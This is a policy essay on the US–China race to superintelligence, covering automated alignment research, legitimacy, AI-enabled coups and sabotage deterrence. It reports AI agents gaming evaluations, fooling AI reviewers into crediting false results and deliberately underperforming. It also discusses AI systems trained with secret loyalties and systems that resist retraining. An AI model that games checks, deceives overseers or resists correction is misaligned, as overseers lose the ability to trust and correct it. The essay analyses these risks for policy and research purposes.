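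Two experiments in 2026 showed how much AI can already do. In the first, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles supervising a superhuman system. They had to find a way for a weak model to teach a stronger one which of two chat answers was better. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

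The winning method did not transfer well, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Claude developed it on small open models, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. On new types of task, it scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in programming. The copies of Claude also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

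The second experiment had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the scores to plan its next attempt. The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

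Claude's best methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after submitting it, while Claude could learn from many attempts. In a more informative trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received little alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's full process.

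Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, so an AI researcher can try dozens of fixes for each one and keep whichever scores best. No comparable score shows whether a model has revealed everything it knows, or whether it would stay loyal once it could overpower its operators. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now quantify many common failures.

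Without an objective score, people or other AI systems have to judge the work, and they can be fooled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports convinced AI reviewers that they had achieved something when they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* describes other difficulties with open-ended research. In the study it covers, agents abandoned promising ideas too early and ignored outside feedback, although the researchers assessed only two AI-written papers.

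The open-ended part of the work may therefore decide how long alignment takes. Suppose a project would take human researchers 24 months, and that AI can do the checkable part ten times as fast but cannot speed up the rest. If three-quarters of the work is checkable, then:

Time needed = 18/10 + 6 = 7.8 months

That is slightly longer than a seven-month lead. If only half of the work is checkable, the project takes 13.2 months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below 12 months, because the open-ended half would still take that long. Automation would help much more if AI became good at open-ended research, but the government would then have to rely more on the AI's judgement.

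### Using AI to align its successors

A government that relies on AI for alignment research has to trust the AI before the research is finished. The Hugging Face investigation was a small example of this. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident.

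They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was investigating. Without AI's help, they could not have covered as much material in the time and would have learned less.

People can sometimes avoid this circularity, because they can use a system they do not trust if they can check its answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, another AI agent checked the code for cheating before a separate program scored each method. A later check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Checking helps least where it is as hard as doing the work. A misaligned system could then perform well on everything measurable but do poor work on the questions that matter most. Anthropic has begun to study defences against AI systems that deliberately underperform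 in alignment research.

Errors could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of correctly aligning its successor, the chance that ten generations in a row succeed is 60 per cent. If people catch and repair half of the failures, that chance rises to 78 per cent. But failures may be harder to catch in later generations, when the systems understand the research much better than people do.

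The usual answer is to use several safeguards at once. If three safeguards each have an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 per cent. If they fail for the same reason, having three is no better than having one. *Returning to ARC* predicts that methods that monitor AI systems or train them not to seek power will break down once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. It argues that these methods could plausibly all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

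### An extra year or two

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. Amodei would also spend it on interpretability, testing and better operations, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

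Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He writes that trying to learn about the alignment of powerful systems from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He also sees little time left, since he worries that misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

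He wants companies and governments to gain the extra time by slowing down together, so that the United States would keep its lead. If the United States instead stopped alone for *D* months, its lead would shrink as follows:

Remaining lead = original lead − (*D* × the rival's speed)

The rival's speed is 1 if it continues at its usual pace and 0.6 if Chinese laboratories slow down as much as in the earlier example of an American pause. The table applies these speeds to the average gap of seven months and to 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range.

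| Length of stop | Rival's speed | Starting from 7 months | Starting from 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | Rival ahead by 5 months | Leader ahead by 12 months |
| One year | 0.6 | About level | Leader ahead by 17 months |
| Two years | 1 | Rival ahead by 17 months | Level |
| Two years | 0.6 | Rival ahead by 7 months | Leader ahead by 10 months |

With a seven-month lead, the United States could not take even the one-year delay, the shorter of Amodei's two, on its own and stay ahead. With a 24-month lead, it could comfortably take the one-year delay. It could take the two-year delay only if China slowed down as well, because otherwise its lead would be gone by the time it finished its safety work.

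Pausing one activity may also gain much less time than the pause lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI doing some of the safety research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

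Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how quickly extra safety work reduces the risk. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and each year of safety work halves it, using a seven-month lead for that work would lower the risk to 33 per cent, and using a 24-month lead would lower it to 12.5 per cent. If halving the risk takes five years of work, the same leads would lower it only to 46 and 38 per cent. Nobody has measured how long it takes to halve the risk, and the experiments so far do not provide a way to estimate it.

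### The case that a short lead is enough

Optimists think developers have already solved much of the problem. Researchers once feared that an AI system would never understand human values, but language models learn much about those values from their training text. Developers have also released models in small steps and corrected each one's faults before building the next. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

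The experiments give this view some support, because the successful fixes needed little data or time. Kutasov and colleagues' best dataset had 3 million tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to nearly match Anthropic's full process on one audit. If fixes for stronger systems are as easy to find, safety work might delay each model by a few days, and even a seven-month lead would be ample.

Interpretability might supply the missing evidence. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported a preliminary estimate that about 90 per cent of the neuron signals in one language model have a single main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers this important work but does not think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. Researchers could know what each part does and still be unable to predict what the whole system will do. But a reliable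 way to read a model's intentions would be valuable, because a model could not defeat it just by recognising a test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

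The optimists' best argument also weakens the case for a race. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. They can do so, he argues, partly because no new model will bring a decisive strategic advantage, since progress is smooth and each model needs a great deal of capital. If he is right, the United States would gain less by reaching superintelligence first. If progress is sudden enough to give the first state a decisive advantage, developers may not have many chances to learn from their failures.

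### The case that no lead is enough

Pessimists reply that people can repair only the faults they can see and survive. Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising their cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A developer might then see fewer failures each month and conclude that its methods were working, when the remaining failures were only harder to find. Christiano does not think developers can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

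On this view, the gap between Amodei's two years and a lead of two or seven months is irrelevant. Researchers do not know which experiment would show that a superintelligence was safe, so they cannot say how long it would take to run. A larger lead would give them more time to look for one, but even that lead could run out before they had an answer.

The incidents of July 2026 somewhat favour the pessimists, since they happened at leading developers and a government institute that were trying to test their models responsibly. The incidents also support the optimists' claim that people can learn from failures, because nobody died and investigators published what went wrong. People can only guess how many more such warnings there will be before a failure they cannot undo.

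Even Lifland sees some value in a lead. He would first pause AI research and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under his plan, a 24-month lead would leave much more room for caution than a seven-month lead, although he would expect neither to be long enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence.

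## Whether the state would control the systems and stay legitimate

If American researchers align a superintelligence before the United States loses its lead, someone will have to decide what it does. That might be the president, a company's chief executive or a committee that nobody elected. A safe win requires the state to control the system and to have the right to use it the way it does. These two conditions partly conflict, because the more completely a few people control the system, the fewer others can stop them from abusing it.

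### Legitimacy at home and abroad

A government can have power without having a right to it. Political philosophers call that right legitimacy, and they disagree about where it comes from. John Locke thought it came from the consent of the people. David Hume objected that most people never consent to their government, and that staying in one's country no more shows consent than staying on a ship does for a man who wakes up on it at sea. Many democratic theorists hold that a government earns the right to rule by winning fair elections and following rules that give each citizen an equal say. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), argued for public justification, meaning that a state should use its power under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse. Other philosophers put rights first and deny that any majority can authorise a government to violate them.

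A race to superintelligence could pass some of these tests and fail others. An elected president who ordered a secret crash programme could claim procedural legitimacy, but could hardly justify the programme to a public that did not know about it. Elections also authorise a government only until the next one. If a superintelligence let the winner of one election make decisions that no later voters could reverse, elections would lose much of what makes them legitimate.

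Legitimacy towards foreigners is harder to establish. If America won, about 96 per cent of the people living under its power would be foreigners with no vote in how it used that power. At most, America could respect their rights and give them reasons they could accept. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever somebody else could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does. On his view, foreigners who depended on America's goodwill would be unfree even if it respected their rights.

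### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone having planned it. The argument has three steps:

1. Whoever builds an aligned AGI has to decide whose instructions and which written principles it follows. Unless somebody arranges otherwise, the project's governing board has the last word, including on changes to those principles.
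2. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the project soon has a superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The board could disarm other countries and prevent them from building a rival system. It could also hand power back, but only if it chose to.

Forethought thinks whether this happens depends on how quickly AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers. If progress is slower, competitors catch up and existing governments cope. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government is far stronger at the start and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply the parts that chip factories need, until it shared the system.

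Even so, the note favours a government project over a private one. A company's AGI would by default answer to its chief executive or its board, and shareholders' meetings are not designed to govern political power. Forethought also expects that a government would eventually seize a successful private project and then have to set up its governance in a hurry.

For countries outside the project, the note recommends major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, partly because the prospect of a world government might otherwise drive them to steal or attack the system. Benefits are easier to promise credibly, because a country can see whether it has received them. Nobody could enforce a promise to respect a country's sovereignty, which is also the weakness of the deal that Aschenbrenner proposed. Forethought also wants the governing arrangement to be temporary, with a binding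 date for renegotiation, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat agreed, but a body strong enough to rule the world could ignore that date.

The note would allow a coalition of democracies to govern the project, and argues that including every country would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters raises the number of people with a say by eight orders of magnitude, but going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive adds only about one more. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. These arguments concern which arrangement would produce the best future. Someone who thinks legitimacy requires consent or a vote would answer that the coalition has no right to rule outsiders,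 regardless of their views on how to govern.

### Systems that obey and systems that refuse

An aligned system has to be aligned with somebody. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call that person or group the alignment target and point out that nothing protects the people outside it. Misaligned AGI might take over, but if AGI is aligned with a small group, that group might use it to take over.

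They think this dilemma can be escaped in principle, because the target could include everyone with a moral claim. But in practice, the techniques that make a model follow its developers' intentions work for anyone who can apply them. A small amount of further training can remove a model's earlier restraints, so its designers could redirect it, and so could a government that pressured them or a thief who stole the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative.

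In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Forethought published in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize a state:

- Loyalty to one leader: AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and all of them obey the person at the top.
- Secret loyalties: somebody trains the systems to appear law-abiding while serving a hidden master, and they pass this loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
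- Exclusive access: a few people can use the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy, and nobody else has anything comparable.

The loyalty of AI soldiers matters because would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If a plot needs ten officers, and each independently has an even chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 0.1 per cent. If the plot instead needs ten copies of one AI model that is 95 per cent likely to refuse such an order, the copies will probably all decide the same way. The plot then has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in getting their help, about 50 times as high as before. Real officers influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller, but a thousand copies of a model would still be closer to one independent check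 on an order than to a thousand.

The obvious remedy is to train the systems to refuse unlawful orders, but even a well-trained system could refuse far more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that the system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders and only 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of ten million orders, it would correctly refuse 990 and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Commanders would see roughly ten mistaken refusals for every justified one, and would want a way to overrule the system. Anyone able to overrule it could also use it to stage a coup. Sending each refusal to an independent court or inspector would solve part of the problem, if the reviewers could work fast enough for a war.

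Retraining can also remove a system's refusal, so the refusal offers no protection if the executive alone can retrain the system. A system that resisted retraining would be a more reliable safeguard against a coup, but it would lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Safety researchers want corrigibility in case they have made a mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that corrigibility would also let someone who gained control of the system repurpose it.

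They describe a related choice between static alignment, in which a system keeps its original goals, and dynamic alignment, in which its goals follow any changes in what its target wants. A state would have trouble with either. A system fixed on today's constitution might defend it against a usurper, but might also resist a lawful amendment. A system that followed every change in its target's wishes would accept the amendment, but if its target was the president, it would also accept the president's usurpation of power. The most promising compromise is to align the system with a procedure instead of a person. It would accept new instructions or retraining only if, say, the executive, a court and a committee of the legislature had all approved. Requiring these approvals would slow down the people in charge, as checks and balances are meant to, so a government in a race would be tempted to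 remove them.

### One project or several

The number of people who could check the leader depends partly on how many organisations have advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts into a single project. A merger would end the race between American companies, and it could pool their computing power and perhaps lengthen the lead over China. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect from theft and more government help protecting them.

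The note gives a plausible reply to each of these points. Regulation could restrain the race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety by encouraging firms to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. Although the weights would be better protected, China would also try harder to steal them. Even a larger lead might go unused, because politicians could find it harder to pause the project at the critical moment if Washington had created it to beat China.

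Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can pay close attention to one project more easily than to several. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain.

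That guess depends partly on the note's estimate that the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10 per cent. Someone who shared Christiano's estimate of around 50 per cent for a hurried race would care much more about ending the competition between American companies, and might accept the risk of a coup to do it.

Having several competing projects creates its own dangers. Each is another company that might cut corners, another target for thieves, and another place where an executive could build a secret loyalty into the AI. If five projects were each as likely to harbour plotters as one large one, there would be about five times as many plots. Competition would then make a successful coup less likely only if it cut each plot's chance of success more than fivefold. Competition may well make a successful coup less likely overall, because the other four projects could detect and resist a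 plot, and because one dominant project would attract more people who want power. But it would not do so if the companies colluded or one pulled far ahead.

Forethought thinks that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between one project and several. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Rules could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. If development stayed with several companies, a central body could approve each large step up in capability. Either way, independent experts would need to check the systems for secret loyalties.

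To stop one company from getting too far ahead, the note also suggests making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. The Institute for Progress calculates that a tenfold difference in computing power amounts to a lead of about 11 months. The conversion is rough because effective computing power also counts better algorithms, but if it is about right, rivals relying on those models could be further behind the leader than China is behind the United States. Each sale to a new buyer would also add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

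The note admits that no plan seen so far is robust enough to contain a single project, and asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. A change in government policy could eliminate an oversight board, but not a competitor with its own chips. Any safeguard that relies on the project's obedience therefore also needs an outside body that could still enforce it after the project succeeds.

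### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The United States is the usual candidate for a legitimate winner. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, still calls it free, but its score fell from 94 out of 100 for 2010 to 84 for 2024. The Economist Intelligence Unit has classed the country as a "flawed democracy" since its index for 2016. Those ratings cover the years before 2026, when a dispute between the government and Anthropic gave more direct evidence about who controls advanced AI and how the government reacts to limits on its use.

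American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws.

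On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence.

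Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond what the statute allowed. The judge saw little evidence that officials really feared sabotage. Shortly before he signed the formal designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and the day after he signed it, his negotiator told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

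In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on a separate designation under another law, upholding the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, and that the company's motives did not matter. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model already in use, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

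Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but the September ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

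The government has a serious argument from democratic theory. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. If Anthropic's technology became as powerful as its chief executive expects, and the company set the conditions for using it, an unelected company would hold public power.

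But officials answer to voters partly through courts and a legislature, and "all lawful uses" lets the executive's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful. Congress could settle the matter by writing its own rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance with AI. Limits set by an elected legislature would have a much better claim to legitimacy than a company's terms of service or a secretary's ultimatum.

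The Washington ruling also affects proposals to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. The majority accepted that a company can be excluded because of restrictions it builds into its model. The case was about uses that the department considered lawful, so a later court might rule differently on a model that refused only plainly illegal orders. Even so, a developer that wants government contracts now has a reason to build in fewer refusals.

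Courts may also be too slow for any plan that relies on judges. The California decision came six months after the ban. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington court took more than six months on an expedited schedule. It had ruled on Anthropic's emergency request within a month, but refused to suspend the designation, saying it would not lightly override the department's judgement during an active military conflict. If AI progress were as fast as the advocates of racing expect, six months could be most of the time between a working superintelligence and an irreversible use of it. A race with China would also let the government cite an emergency throughout.

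The dispute shows that the administration was prepared to punish a developer for public criticism and that a court was prepared to rule against the administration, but a single dispute cannot show how the United States would behave with a superintelligence.

### Who holds the controls now

The California court found that Anthropic trains Claude and decides what it will refuse. Once a copy is running on the Pentagon's systems, however, the company cannot see the department's questions, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were therefore only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

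| Decision | Who makes it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| How to train a model and what it refuses | The company | Its own policies and a voluntary accord |
| Whether to release a new model | The company | The same accord, and some state laws |
| Whether the military uses a company's models | The defense secretary | Courts, after several months |
| What the military does with a model it already has | The Defense Department | The law, and a contract the company cannot police |

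The government can thus cut a company off in an afternoon, but has much less say over what the company builds. It has tried to gain more since September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that the accord calls for internal oversight, independent assessments and monitoring by company boards. It specifies no penalties. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's anger. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the president's anger is a real threat but has little to do with safety.

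On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to assess the risks and recommend what the federal government should do. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation. The task force can consult companies, consumers and religious groups, but VOA notes that it has no regulatory authority of its own, so it could not order a developer to halt a dangerous training run.

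Congress could provide that authority, but it has not enacted any of the frontier AI bills before it. A law that let a federal agency block dangerous models would strengthen the state's control over companies. It would do less to keep the state legitimate if the agency answered only to the president, who could then stop a company from releasing a system and still use it himself. To constrain the president as well as companies, Congress would have to apply the rules to the government's own models and give inspectors, courts or its own committees the access they need to enforce them.

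The Defense Production Act could give the state more control without any new law. Presidents have used this 1950 statute to put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and the "DX Rating" that the US-China Commission wanted for AI supplies is part of the same system. Hegseth threatened to go further and use the Act to make a company supply a product on terms it had refused. He chose the ban instead, so the California case did not settle whether the Act allows that.

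If the United States entered the last stage of a race today, private companies would hold the systems and the executive would be able to coerce those companies. A president who decided late in the race that the state must control the systems would probably have to take control quickly, before Congress had decided who would check the president's power over them.

### If an authoritarian state won instead

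Advocates of racing can accept all this and still prefer an American victory. China's government already controls its developers more tightly. VOA describes rules that let it require companies nationwide to submit to security assessments, register their algorithms and take corrective action. But the same rules cover politically sensitive content, which connects them to censorship and surveillance. China's government would probably control a superintelligence more easily than the American government would, but lack legitimacy from the start, because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the Communist Party or expect a court to overrule it.

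The Anthropic case supports this comparison. The company defied the defense secretary in public, sued him and won in one court. It still sells its products, and several agencies were discussing its Mythos model with it within two months of the ban. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company defying its government like this and staying in business.

But how much an American victory is worth depends on how likely American democracy is to survive it, and the way the country races could change that. Leaving aside war and loss of control:

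P(despotism) = P(China wins) + P(United States wins) × P(American despotism | United States wins)

Suppose, with invented figures, that private companies would give the United States a 60 per cent chance of winning and that 10 per cent of its victories would end in despotism. A centralised project might raise the chance of winning to 75 per cent but also raise the chance of despotism after a victory to 30 per cent. Then:

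Private companies: 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.46

Centralised project: 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.30) = 0.475

The project makes an American victory much more likely and a free world slightly less likely. If good safeguards cut the project's risk of despotism from 30 to 15 per cent, the total risk of despotism falls to 36 per cent, and centralising becomes the better choice by a wide margin. An advocate who wants to win to prevent tyranny should therefore care about those safeguards almost as much as about the lead. Rules that shortened the lead by a month could be worth adopting if they made a domestic seizure of power much less likely.

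The comparison also looks different to people outside the two countries. A Brazilian or a Nigerian could vote in neither, and would have to guess how either government would treat foreigners if it won. An American government that still faced a free press, independent courts and elections would give foreigners some indirect protection, because Americans could object on their behalf. That protection would be only as strong as American voters' interest in people abroad, and it would disappear if the government stopped answering to its own citizens.

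## How a rival state would respond

China's government could respond before it knew whether an American superintelligence would serve Americans or foreigners well. It could accept second place, race harder, bargain, steal the system or try to destroy it. Its choice would depend on what its leaders thought superintelligence could do to them and how much they would risk to stop it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

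In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the rival to choose sabotage. They reason that one state's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence threatens its rivals because the state could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system would endanger everyone if it doesn't. The rivals would therefore disable the project while they still could, and a state that expected this would hesitate to start one. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

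A rival could escalate in steps:

1. Espionage: spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattack: hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Physical attack: missiles or drones destroy data centres.
5. Wider hostilities: the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

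The early steps give the other side time to back down. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to tell one another what would provoke an attack, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Their argument also counts against the Manhattan Project for AGI that the US-China Commission recommended, because a rival could easily find such a large project and would know what it was for.

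In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sets out what this kind of deterrence needs. There has to be a red line that a state must cross to reach superintelligence, and rivals have to be able to see and explain it. They also have to be able and willing to carry out their threat. Finally, the government they threaten has to weigh the harm against the prize and conclude that the harm is greater.

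### Red lines and false alarms

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. A state could also approach the line gradually, by automating a little more research each month. Setting the line earlier is difficult because a better programming model is also a better AI researcher, so a rival would have to object to ordinary commercial progress. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, so foreign spies have little chance of predicting it.

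Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare AI sabotage with nuclear deterrence on several points:

| What deterrence relies on | Nuclear attack | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A missile launch | Progress in small steps |
| Visibility | Early-warning systems detect missiles | Developers could hide or disperse the work |
| A known culprit | Usually obvious | AI could help an attacker imitate another country |
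| An effective response | Near-certain devastation | Developers could rebuild or move |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Few governments have adopted it |

In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that MAIM is a threat to strike first, not to retaliate. A state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, so the difficulty of identifying the saboteur matters less. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. And they expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

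Vague threats do sometimes deter, but a vague threat to strike first leaves more room for error than a vague threat to retaliate, because the state making it has to act on a guess about the future. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible mistakes. A rival could miss a real breakthrough, or it could take normal work for a threat and attack. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an American project is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that Chinese intelligence would detect a real breakthrough 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Then:

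P(real breakthrough | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two in three alarms would be false, even with spies this good. Inspection would help, but Abecassis sees using threats to obtain it as circular, because the rival needs a credible threat to win access but can't know when to carry it out without that access.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes the unusual view that a faster and more open race might be safer, because she thinks the main danger is a long period of such uncertainty before AGI. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, answers that speed leads developers to cut corners. Her argument also depends on openness, which a government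 that feared sabotage would be reluctant to allow.

### Whether sabotage would work

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that either country could carry out the larger threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their judgement that one country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other only with nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the threat would deter a state determined to race. A state that stops its programme out of fear loses it just as surely as if its rival had destroyed it, so it may as well continue and hope the rival does not attack.

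Cyberattacks are easier but might only cause delay. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, according to Abecassis. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier copy of the model if something goes wrong. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped the other.

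A delay could still help China a great deal. If sabotage set American developers back six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the average American lead would shrink from seven months to one. China might therefore attack in order to catch up, though Abecassis is probably right that the prospect of a delay would not deter a government that expected to dominate the world. Hendrycks has made a similar point about theft, which he counts as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap. Whether China used sabotage or theft, the United States would lose the time it had meant to spend on safety.

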